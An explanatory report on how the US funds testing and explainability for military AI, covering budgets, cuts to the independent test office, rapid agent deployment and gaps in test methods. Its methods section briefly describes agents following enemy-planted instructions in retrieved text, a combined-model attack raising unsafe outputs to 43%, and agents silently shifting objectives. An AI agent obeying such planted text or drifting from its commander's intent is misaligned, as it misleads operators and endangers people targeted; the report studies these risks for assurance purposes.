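# How governments can fund testing and explainability research for military AI at the pace of deployment

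## What are testing and explainability, and who pays for them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, flag possible targets and draft plans, often for a person who then decides what to do. Test and evaluation is the work of finding out how such software behaves. Testing means collecting evidence under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria. Explainability is how well a system's users can learn why it gave an output and when it is likely to fail. In the United States, money for both passes through several offices and a budget process that can delay a new project for months.

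A staff officer in a headquarters might use an AI tool that reads incoming intelligence and recommends targets or courses of action for the commander. The officer passes on or rejects each recommendation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case, Agent Network, which the US Department of Defense launched in June 2026. Its AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps and call on other software) scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department has also used the secondary title Department of War since September 2025, under an executive order.

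### Testing the tool

In developmental testing, contractors and government staff try the tool while engineers are still designing it, to find and fix faults. They might run it on old imagery for which analysts already know what was on the ground, and count how often it mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher.

Operational testing comes later, and the government does it. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". That last phrase matters for an AI tool because a typical user is someone like a captain near the end of a night shift with a poor data link, not the vendor's engineer.

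Live-fire testing examines how well a system set up for combat survives attack and how well it destroys its targets. Most of this has little to do with a program on a headquarters server. But a note elsewhere in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code includes cyber attacks and electromagnetic operations among the threats in "full spectrum survivability and lethality testing," and those threats could reach the officer's tool.

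The department has traditionally run its initial operational tests on the small first batch off the production line, before full-rate production, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That order suits a missile, but software has no comparable first batch because a vendor can copy it to every headquarters overnight. Someone therefore has to choose when to field the tool (put it into the hands of operational units) and how much to test it first. The department can also buy through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which allows rapid prototyping and fielding and skips many traditional steps. Integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, is one way to save time without dropping tests. GAO notes that it can reveal design faults early and may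 shrink the dedicated operational test at the end.

### Explaining, understanding and showing that it works

When the officer asks why the tool recommended a particular building, the answer explains one output. People easily confuse such an explanation with an understanding of the model's internal workings or with proof that the tool performs well, but a developer can have any of these without the others.

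The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out to build systems that could answer the officer. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as AI that gives users its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and a sense of how it will behave in future. Their example is an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to report, when the algorithm often raises false alarms.

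Researchers can produce an explanation of this kind without knowing what happens inside the model. In model induction, one family of methods that Gunning and Aha describe, the researcher varies the inputs, observes the outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. The officer then sees an explanation drawn from the simpler model. That explanation may be clear and even useful but still misdescribe what the original model computed.

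Seeing a system's internals does not necessarily help the officer either. Early AI systems worked by explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, but Gunning and Aha report that these traces did not meet users' needs. Richard and colleagues write that developers cannot even interpret the internal mechanisms of frontier systems, today's most capable models, so evaluators rely mainly on observing how a model responds to inputs they have selected. Those observations are incomplete, and some failures appear only after deployment.

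Suppose testers run the tool on 1,000 past cases and it is right in 940. This is good evidence of how it performs on similar cases, but the results don't show why it chose this building tonight. The 94% accuracy also may not hold if the enemy has changed its camouflage since those cases.

Explainability depends on testing in one respect. Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation's value can't be scored automatically, because it lies in what the explanation does for a person. Researchers have to run experiments in which people do a task with and without explanations, and measure their satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance, and whether they trust the system when they should. So a budget for explainability has to cover participants' time as well as software. For a military tool, the participants should ideally be trained officers.

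### The officer and the tool together

The officer and the tool form a human-machine team, meaning one or more people and AI systems that share a task. Testers should evaluate the team's joint performance. Suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An officer who accepts them all acts on ten bad ones. An officer who rejects ten at random will, on average, reject nine good recommendations and only one bad one. That is usually a poor trade, though perhaps not if the bad recommendation is to strike a hospital. The commander would like an officer who rejects only the ten wrong recommendations. Accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong is called appropriate reliance, and neither the tool's accuracy nor the officer's rejection rate measures it.

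Richard and colleagues treat the operator's reliance on the technology as a separate performance variable. They add that a new tool changes who decides what and who knows what in a headquarters, so the team can get better or worse even when the technology stays the same.

Developers and testers can turn test results into grounds for using the tool by building an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that, in a given theatre with given sensor feeds, officers who use the tool nominate fewer wrong targets than officers who do not. The evidence might be the results of a trial with forty officers. The argument explains why results from those officers, feeds and weeks are relevant to the theatre. Richard and colleagues regard the argument as the weakest part for AI agents. An agent that keeps a memory of past sessions differs slightly from the system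 that testers examined a month ago, even if nobody has installed an update. A programme can therefore complete every required test and still have little basis for its claim.

After testing, whoever decides whether to field the system weighs the testers' judgement along with operational need, cost and schedule. This decision-maker is typically outside the test organisation.

### Who does what in the United States

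Most of the people who would sit beside the officer during a trial work for the military services. The main agencies for operational testing are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. Each military department must promptly report its operational test results to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office).

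Congress created that office in 1983 to oversee weapons testing independently. By law, the President appoints its director with the Senate's consent and must give both houses the reasons for any removal. The director can take views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and approves the operational test plans of major acquisition programmes. The President's budget must state the office's funding separately, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10*, a summary of the statute. Congress has used the office's reports in funding decisions, but the office has taken them off its public website after deep staff cuts that the Secretary ordered in 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

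The director may advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering sets policy for that testing and supervises the Test Resource Management Center. The center reviews budgets for the major test ranges, approves significant changes to test facilities, and runs two programmes, one for central investment in test capability and one for test science and technology. The services and defence agencies must also send the center their proposed test budgets, and the center's director certifies to the Secretary whether they are adequate. The statute requires the Secretary to report any inadequate budget to Congress, but an editorial note in the U.S. Code lists that duty among those that ended on 31 December 2021, so Congress may no longer be told when a test budget is inadequate.

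The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the department's adoption of AI. Its Responsible AI Division was short of staff in early 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The office used to report to the deputy secretary of defense, who moved it under the research and engineering chief, an under secretary, in August 2025 to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts feared that the move would bury the department's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work much more quickly.

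One under secretary therefore oversees the push to adopt AI, developmental test policy and the condition of the test ranges. This could make it easier to match test capacity to new tools. But the same official could also settle conflicts between testing and schedules without anyone outside knowing, at least until the operational test office gets involved.

DARPA funds research. Its explainable AI programme, which began in May 2017, paid 11 teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation, with the Naval Research Laboratory as independent evaluator. Another part of the department still has to adopt the methods that such a programme produces and pay for their use.

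### How the money arrives

By law the President must send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October, though the request is often late. Congress then acts on it in two separate laws. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorizes amounts for programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) states that this act provides no budget authority. To spend money, the department needs an appropriation, which comes in a law written by the appropriations committees. Congress can therefore order a test programme in one act and not fund it in the other. It can also fence money, which means withholding part of a budget until the department meets a stated requirement.

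The department divides its request for research, development, test and evaluation into numbered lines called program elements. Congress can see an activity and raise or cut its funding at this level. A committee can protect the money for testing the officer's tool, or notice that it has shrunk, if testing has its own program element. If that money is part of a larger line for the tool, the committee sees only the total. Although the name of the whole account includes testing, its money also pays for inventing and designing new systems. Congress appropriated $145.9 billion to the account for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

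The funding described so far is discretionary, meaning Congress votes on it each year in appropriations acts. For fiscal 2027 the department asked for $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding, plus $350 billion in mandatory funding for priorities including AI, through a separate one-off law called reconciliation. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress gives up some control this way, because the armed services committees handle the money instead of the appropriations committees, and the 2025 reconciliation law came without the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. The appeal for the department is flexibility, since it has five years to commit the 2025 money.

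The mandatory money for 2027 may never arrive. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged on 5 December 2026 that a big defence reconciliation bill probably would not pass, though he still hoped to reach the same total by other means. The Senate's draft defence appropriation moves $69 billion, about a fifth of the mandatory money requested, into the regular budget, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

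When Congress has not passed its appropriations by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's funding level. According to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026), the Defense Department avoided one in only 12 of the last 49 fiscal years. A standard clause in these resolutions forbids "new starts", activities that had no funding the year before. Of the 74 acquisition programmes GAO surveyed, 36 reported schedule effects, such as late contracts. GAO did not choose a representative sample, and says the data are often inadequate to measure the harm precisely. It found that the department committed research and test money more slowly early in the year when a resolution lasted more than three months.

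In fiscal 2026, a new project on testing AI tools could not have started on that year's regular funding until four months into the year. The year opened with a 42-day shutdown, followed by a continuing resolution that barred new research programmes and then a second, shorter shutdown. Congress did not pass the full appropriation until 3 February 2026. Work funded with money left over from earlier years could continue.

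Under the clause, developers can keep improving the officer's tool through the stopgap if it had funding last year. A first project to work out how to test the tool has to wait, unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, and Representative Joe Courtney expects Congress to extend it into March, with anomalies for some urgent programmes, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. On that timetable, a new testing or explainability project in the 2027 request would start with little more than half the fiscal year left.

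## Is evaluation keeping pace with deployment?

According to public figures, independent operational testing is falling behind deployment. Funding for test technology and facilities is growing fast, but the budget's summary tables do not show how much of it is for AI.

Evaluation's pace can be measured by money, coverage or time, and public data are better for some of these than others. The money measure is what the department spends on evaluation for each dollar of research and development. Budget exhibits give this figure for the department as a whole but not for AI, because much AI spending sits inside larger budget lines. Coverage is the share of programmes that independent testers oversee. GAO's work gives that share for the middle tier of acquisition, but there seems to be no public count of the department's AI systems, so outsiders can't calculate the share for AI. Time is the number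 of days between a vendor's update to a model and the end of a test on the updated version. This measure would matter most to the officer with the targeting tool, but there seem to be no public figures for it.

### What the department is fielding

The Department of War (2026) set the current pace of deployment in its AI strategy, a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. The strategy creates seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader and six months to give users a first demonstration.

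Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology firms to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network builds AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Ender's Foundry works on simulation. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more active. The other two serve the whole department. GenAI.mil offers commercial AI models to three million staff, and Enterprise Agents is a playbook for using agents in office work.

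Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to work with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and to make that speed a primary criterion in buying models because, he said, the department could not keep using models that are months or years old. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

Testing comes up in the memorandum mainly as an obstacle. Hegseth listed test and evaluation alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing as areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major programmes, but much of the testing of a software tool on a headquarters server is probably required by department policy, which the board can waive.

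The strategy does propose a way to evaluate AI, which is to give operators the tools, collect their feedback within days and release updates. The digital and AI office has to track deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. But usage is a poor measure of appropriate reliance, because an officer who accepts every recommendation, including the ten bad ones in a hundred, would score well on it.

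In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, who heads the digital and AI office, told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for targeting and command, had more than 50,000 users (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users, and the office had trained just over 30,000 people on it, or about one for every 40 users. Staff had also used GenAI.mil to deploy more than 60,000 AI agents. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, Stanley credited his office's tools with helping forces strike more than 13,000 targets and with cutting targeting timelines from days to seconds. He said the remaining question was how to scale the technology, not whether it works.

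The count of thirteen thousand strikes measures output. Stanley gave no figure for how often the tools recommended the wrong target or how often an officer caught the mistake, and without those figures Congress can't judge whether the human-machine team works.

The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the six-month deadline, according to MeriTalk. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners and Palantir and Lumbra as contractors. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout and said the agents do not select or strike targets themselves. It did not name the testers or give dates. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026),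 a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme said many offices were enthusiastically starting to deploy agents, but acknowledged that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

The largest budget figure on the deployment side is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drone swarms and other autonomous systems. Its budget was $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much. Only $1.0 billion of the request is discretionary. The rest depends on the reconciliation bill, which the White House budget director no longer expects to pass. If the bill fails and nothing replaces it, the group's budget would still grow about fourfold in one year.

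### What the department spends on evaluation

The figures in the table below come from the April 2026 edition of the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the budget exhibit that lists every research program element. The 2026 column includes money from the 2025 reconciliation law, and the 2027 column shows requested funding.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
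| Operational test appropriation | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| of which: operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| of which: live-fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| of which: operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central test investment programme | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
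| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Developmental test and evaluation | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| All defence research funding | 143,346 | 210,385 | 343,689 |
| Operational test appropriation as a share of all research funding | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The operational test appropriation pays for the operational test office and its work. In 2025 the department spent $1 on it for every $411 of research funding, and the 2027 request includes $1 for every $3,059. A smaller appropriation mainly reduces independent scrutiny of trials. The trials don't shrink in proportion, because the services run most of them.

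Some of the fall in the share occurs because the research totals for 2026 and 2027 include mandatory money, while the operational test appropriation has none. On discretionary money alone, the share goes from 0.24% to 0.23% in 2026 and 0.05% in the 2027 request. The 2026 drop therefore nearly disappears, but the 2027 request still cuts the share by more than three-quarters.

The cut from 2026 to 2027 is $223.8 million, including $97.1 million from live-fire testing. A year earlier, the department had requested $206.1 million for live-fire testing, according to HigherGov's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, a page on a site that compiles budget documents. A little of the money may have moved to a new $9.0 million live-fire line under the Secretary's office. The live-fire cut has little effect on a headquarters software tool.

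HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses* describes the purpose of the $76.5 million line, which has no 2027 request, as managing and modernizing test policy, processes and methods across the department. AI testing lacks methods more than anything else, so this is probably the part of the cut that harms it most. The department may intend to do the same work under another heading, but the R-1 has no obvious successor line.

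By contrast, funding for Test and Evaluation Science and Technology, which develops ways to test new kinds of weapons, grows more than twelvefold in two years. All of the 2027 request is discretionary, so it does not depend on reconciliation. The growth looks larger because it starts from a low base. HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* lists $968.7 million for 2023, before the funding shrank. Even so, the 2027 request is 15 times the $248 million that the department's March 2024 budget forecast for that year. Funding for the central test investment programme, which pays for equipment and facilities, rises by 43% in the 2027 request.

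Together, the five test accounts in the table rise from 1.2% of research funding in 2025 to 1.6% in 2026, and stay at that share in the 2027 request. Without any mandatory money, the 2027 share would be about 2.5%. These figures count against the claim that the Pentagon is defunding testing as a whole. The department is requesting much more money to build testing capacity and much less for the independent office that judges the results.

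The budget description that HigherGov summarizes does not mention AI, so it does not show how much of the growth is for AI. It covers three projects in the science and technology line: tests for the modernization of nuclear weapons, tests for hypersonic missiles and other fast weapons, and better use of the radio spectrum for sending test data. However, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023) records that Congress added $76.25 million in fiscal 2023 for a project called Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test. One other project in the same line received an addition of $298.5 million.

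The AI addition was about 8% of the line's total spending that year. If AI had the same share of the 2027 request, it would get roughly $300 million, nearly three times the entire operational test appropriation. But that is a guess based on a four-year-old proportion, and almost all of the new money could just as easily be for hypersonics. The R-1 gives only one total for the line. Longer exhibits like the one from 2023 break such totals down by project, so a congressional committee could easily get the answer by asking.

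### Where the AI assurance money went

AI assurance used to have its own budget line, program element 0606135D8Z, which funded the digital and AI office's Responsible AI Division. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* lists what the division spent the money on: a toolkit for developers, an online assurance portal, templates for documenting models and data, and support for red-teaming frontier AI (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

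The Responsible AI budget line was always small, at $13.0 million in 2024 and $8.9 million in 2025, and the department has requested nothing since. According to the budget description, the funding is being "consolidated and realigned", but the description does not specify where the money will go, and it cannot be traced further.

In the R-1, the digital and AI office's main demonstration line fell from $330.3 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, while the line next to it, Alpha-1 Development Activities, rose from $48.5 million to $645.9 million. The 2027 request for Alpha-1 is $1.47 billion, about a third of it mandatory. These changes look like a general reshuffle. The assurance work may have moved to Alpha-1 with everything else, or it may have ended. Nine million dollars would be 1.4% of Alpha-1's 2026 total, too little to notice in the summary tables.

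### How much independent oversight is left

The operational test office had between 237 and 266 programmes on its testing oversight list from fiscal 2021 to 2024. In a review of the office published in June 2026, GAO found that the list dropped from 265 programmes to 173 in 2025.

Not all of that drop is lost oversight. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged and others no longer existed, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reported on GAO's review. In other cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. But after four fairly stable years, the list shrank by a third in the same year that the office lost most of its staff, so the two are probably related.

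The middle tier of acquisition matters more for AI because it is one of the fast routes for a new tool. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier efforts. By February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 of these efforts. The law does not explicitly place middle-tier programmes under the office's oversight. The office's action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

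This concern is unproven. GAO did not report any system that reached troops with a fault that better oversight would have caught, and the people who raised the concern have an interest in a larger office. But an office that examines 15 efforts would struggle to find out what happened in the other 95.

Even full coverage of the middle tier might miss the tools that are spreading fastest. Stanley presented the pace-setting projects to Congress as a quicker alternative to traditional programmes of record, which are formal programmes with their own long-term budgets. The oversight list may therefore not have been designed to cover GenAI.mil and its 60,000 agents. The Maven Smart System, by contrast, is moving from a special project to a programme of record, which should make it easier to oversee.

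Hegseth ordered the staff cuts on 27 May 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). Reports of the cuts differ because they count different things. Military Times reports that authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The authorized civilian positions listed by unit in GAO's review add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026.

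The counts agree on the low point of 30 but differ by 37 at the start. The 20 vacancies could explain part of the gap. So could posts in the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganization abolished and which has no row in the table. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who counted people instead of positions and put the office at 94 before the cut, with 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

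The number 45 can also be confusing because it refers to two different counts. Hegseth's memorandum allowed the office 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, 45 in total. GAO's 45 for January 2026 are all civilian positions, and show a partial recovery. Measured against the 126 authorized positions, the office lost 76% of its civilian strength and has since recovered to a little over a third of the authorized number, or half of the 89 in the table.

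The cyber and space units have regained staff faster than most of the others. The loss of the emerging technologies directorate is probably worse for AI than it looks from the headcount, especially since the budget line for test methods has also ended. Some of the remaining staff now follow programmes outside their expertise, and for about two months they lost access to central test data.

### The time between an update and a test

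Hegseth's strategy requires monthly reports on how fast the pace-setting projects deploy. There is no requirement to report how long it takes to test what they deploy, so the required reports don't allow the comparison that would best show whether testing is keeping pace.

A hypothetical schedule shows why the speed of testing matters. Suppose a vendor releases a new model every 90 days, and each version reaches the headquarters 30 days after release. Testers start that day and take 60 days to recruit officers, run a trial and write it up, finishing on day 90. The next version arrives on day 120, so the officers have test results for only 30 of the 90 days they use each version. If testing takes 100 days instead, the results arrive ten days after the version has been replaced, and the officers never use a tested model.

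Testers could do better by starting on the day of public release, which in the same example would give the officers results for 60 of the 90 days. They could also reuse evidence from the last version where they have reason to think the change makes no difference. Either way, someone has to record when each version arrived and when its test ended. The department already collects arrival dates for its deployment reports, so adding the test end dates would cost very little.

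### Is slow delivery the greater danger?

The Pentagon argues that delay also kills. At the National War College in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something faulty or wasteful, and operational risk is the chance that troops lose a fight or die because they lack something they need. If a tool would help a unit spot incoming drones, the unit is in more danger while the tool waits to be tested. In the AI strategy, Hegseth applied the same reasoning to models, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning roughly the risks of AI that does not quite do what people want.

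There are good reasons to deploy new models quickly. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, holding it back for a test means more errors in the meantime. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, called the department's access to these AI systems "long overdue" in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Even the operational test office (DOT&E) agrees that testing has to change. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes an urgent need to adopt new approaches for complex software and treats the overhaul of acquisition as both an opportunity and a challenge. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but also reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

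Critics reply that the savings are false. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that fielding faulty weapons will cost far more than the cuts save, and that troops will go into combat with equipment nobody has properly vetted. The watchdog group POGO's fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* questions whether such a small office can still carry out its legal duties. In August 2026 members of the armed services committees wrote to Hegseth asking for the analysis behind the cuts. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), says the department had provided no justification as of May and had missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganization affected testing.

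Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year in his memorandum, but they are hard to find. The whole operational test appropriation was $348.7 million in 2025 and barely changed in 2026. Even if Congress granted the 2027 request in full, the appropriation would be only $236 million below its 2025 level. The rest of the savings may be in other accounts, but the department has not shown where.

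A more basic weakness is that the Pentagon assumes the independent testers were causing the delay. In its memorandum, it blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office for slowing deployment, but didn't name a system that had reached troops late because of them. Critics also can't yet point to a faulty system that got through because the office shrank.

Without either kind of evidence, a lot depends on how a given system fails. When a cheap drone has a bad guidance program, it flies into a hillside, the unit complains, and the vendor can send a fix within days. Fielding early and learning from use makes sense there. A tool that recommends targets can fail without anyone noticing. The officer accepts a wrong recommendation, the strike goes ahead, and it is recorded as one more target hit. Operators can't report an error they don't know about, so somebody has to check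 the recommendations against what was on the ground.

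## Which test methods for AI and human-machine teams still have to be developed?

Testers can already measure how often a tool that does not change makes a given mistake, if they can run enough trials. They lack validated methods for a tool that remembers past sessions, picks its own sources and works with other AI agents. They also have no agreed standard for deciding whether an officer is able to supervise such a tool.

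### How many trials it takes

Suppose the worst thing the targeting tool could do is recommend a strike on a working hospital. Testers run it on past cases with a hospital near the target and check each recommendation against what was on the ground. If the tool's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a tool failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

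n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need 2,995. A single failure means the test falls short, unless the plan allows for one, which raises the number of trials for the 1% target from 299 to 473. The stricter target is reasonable when the failure is a recommendation to strike a hospital. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, a headquarters that handles 100 cases a day where this error is possible would get such a recommendation about every ten days.

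These numbers apply to one version of the tool. The Pentagon wants users to have new models within 30 days of release. If the vendor replaces the model every month and no test evidence carries over to the new version, testers need 3,588 failure-free trials a year for the 1% target and 35,940 for the 0.1% target. If they could show that only one update in four needed a full retest, the 1% target would take 897 trials a year, plus the work needed to show this.

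Even the larger totals are feasible for an important tool. If an officer spent ten minutes on each case, 3,588 trials would take 598 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. The 35,940 trials would occupy roughly three officers full time for a year. But the formula is valid only if the trials are independent of each other, representative of real operations, and all of the same system.

Tests can easily violate the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose testers run 300 trials over 30 nights, ten each night. Trials from the same night tend to fail together because they share weather and a sensor feed. With a modest correlation of 0.2 within each night, the usual correction for clustered data divides 300 by 2.8, leaving the equivalent of 107 independent trials. Even if all 300 trials succeed, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 2.8%.

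An AI agent makes this worse because its errors can carry over from one trial to the next. If it wrongly concludes that a building is an ammunition depot and stores that in memory, it may repeat the error in the next fifty sessions. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make margins of error too narrow even when the average is usable. The test cases also have to resemble the ones the tool will meet in use, which is difficult because an enemy works hard to prevent it.

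### Eight assumptions behind established methods

Richard and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind existing test methods, because more trials can't fix a method whose assumptions are wrong. They screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what was tested, at what stage, and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen specialists.

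They sorted the practices by eight dimensions: functional performance, non-functional performance (such as speed and cost), robustness, behavioural stability, differences in performance between conditions, security, safety and human-machine teaming. They also sorted them into three stages: component tests, tests of the integrated system, and monitoring after deployment. From the descriptions, they worked out what each method assumes about the system under test. They grouped the resulting eight assumptions into four clusters and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

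Richard and colleagues base their argument on documents and ran no tests of their own. They acknowledge that classified programmes or the unwritten habits of experienced testers may already fill some of the gaps. But the mechanisms they describe are concrete enough to follow in the officer's headquarters.

Specifiability, the first cluster, covers three things that testers expect to know in advance: what the system can do, what inputs it will get, and what other systems it connects to. Testers can't try everything a system can do, so they group cases that should produce similar behaviour and try one from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas, and the other is the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might put them in the same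 group, try only the maintenance unit, and never test the dangerous move.

Testers can't fully control an agent's inputs because the agent selects what to look up. If they add cloud cover to a scenario and the agent responds by consulting a different database, they can't easily tell which change caused any new errors. The text it retrieves may also contain instructions planted by an enemy, which the agent can follow as if they were orders. Checking the text's format won't catch them. If someone connects another intelligence feed after the test, the officer is using an untested configuration.

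The stability cluster concerns whether test results stay valid over time. Each step an agent takes becomes the starting point for its next, so small differences grow. Two staffs using the same planning tool on the same problem can therefore get different plans without either making a mistake. Yet testers assume that repeated trials come from one stable process, that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and that the system keeps the same objective.

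Evidence can also go out of date without an update, because an agent's memory keeps changing. When the night shift hands over, the new officer inherits a mixture of what the sensors detected and what the tool inferred. The tool might also change its objectives and rank bridges above radar sites, either because of new intelligence or because it misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the officer can't tell which from the list.

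Composability is the assumption that tests of a system's parts are a good guide to the whole. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes, and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound, but if the three assume different positions for the same battalion, the combined plan fails. Richard and colleagues cite a security experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's requests when attacked individually, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment shows why passing individual tests is not enough, but it was a deliberate attack on two models, so the 43% figure doesn't apply to tests of command systems.

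Testing the whole assembly is also difficult because ordinary variation between runs can hide the effect of a design. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents that Richard and colleagues discuss, the reported effect was smaller than this variation. A tester who compared two such designs with a handful of runs would mostly be measuring noise.

The last cluster, supervisability, has only one assumption, that a human operator can act as a control. The operator needs an accurate idea of what the tool is doing, the authority to stop it, and enough time to do so. Public assurances about AI in command often rest on this assumption.

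### Claims that testers could support

The published methods cannot support a claim as broad as "this tool is safe for headquarters use". Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims once the methods mature, and they propose ten such claims. The table below applies them to the officer's tool.

| Claim | What testers would have to show | Candidate method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
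| Bounded mission | The tool is fit for one stated role and setting | Sample scenarios from a declared operating range, as developers of self-driving cars do | An enemy does not stay inside the declared range |
| Correct steps | Reviewers can spot a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Check each step in the agent's log | Labelling steps is slow, and AI judges make mistakes |
| Enforceable limits | Software checks high-consequence actions before the agent takes them | Formal rules at the point where the agent calls other software | A commander's intent is too vague to turn into a formal rule |
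| Detecting change | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory | A steady average can hide unstable cases |
| Diagnosing change | They can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Replay runs, or alter the memory and compare | Developers rarely record where each memory came from |
| Correcting errors | A correction reaches everything that depends on the error in time | Trace and repair the dependent conclusions | Damage can build up before every copy changes |
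| Predictable assembly | Any departure from the results for single agents is measured and limited | Test the whole assembly while varying its design | The number of combinations grows very quickly |
| Visible interfaces | Testers can observe and test what agents send each other | Distort messages and measure the effect further along | Free text has no specification to test against |
| Traceable failures | They can find where an error began and how it spread | Plant known faults and follow them | Checks at handovers miss well-formed but false content |
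| Emergent behaviour | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the assembly | Monitor for declining stability | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

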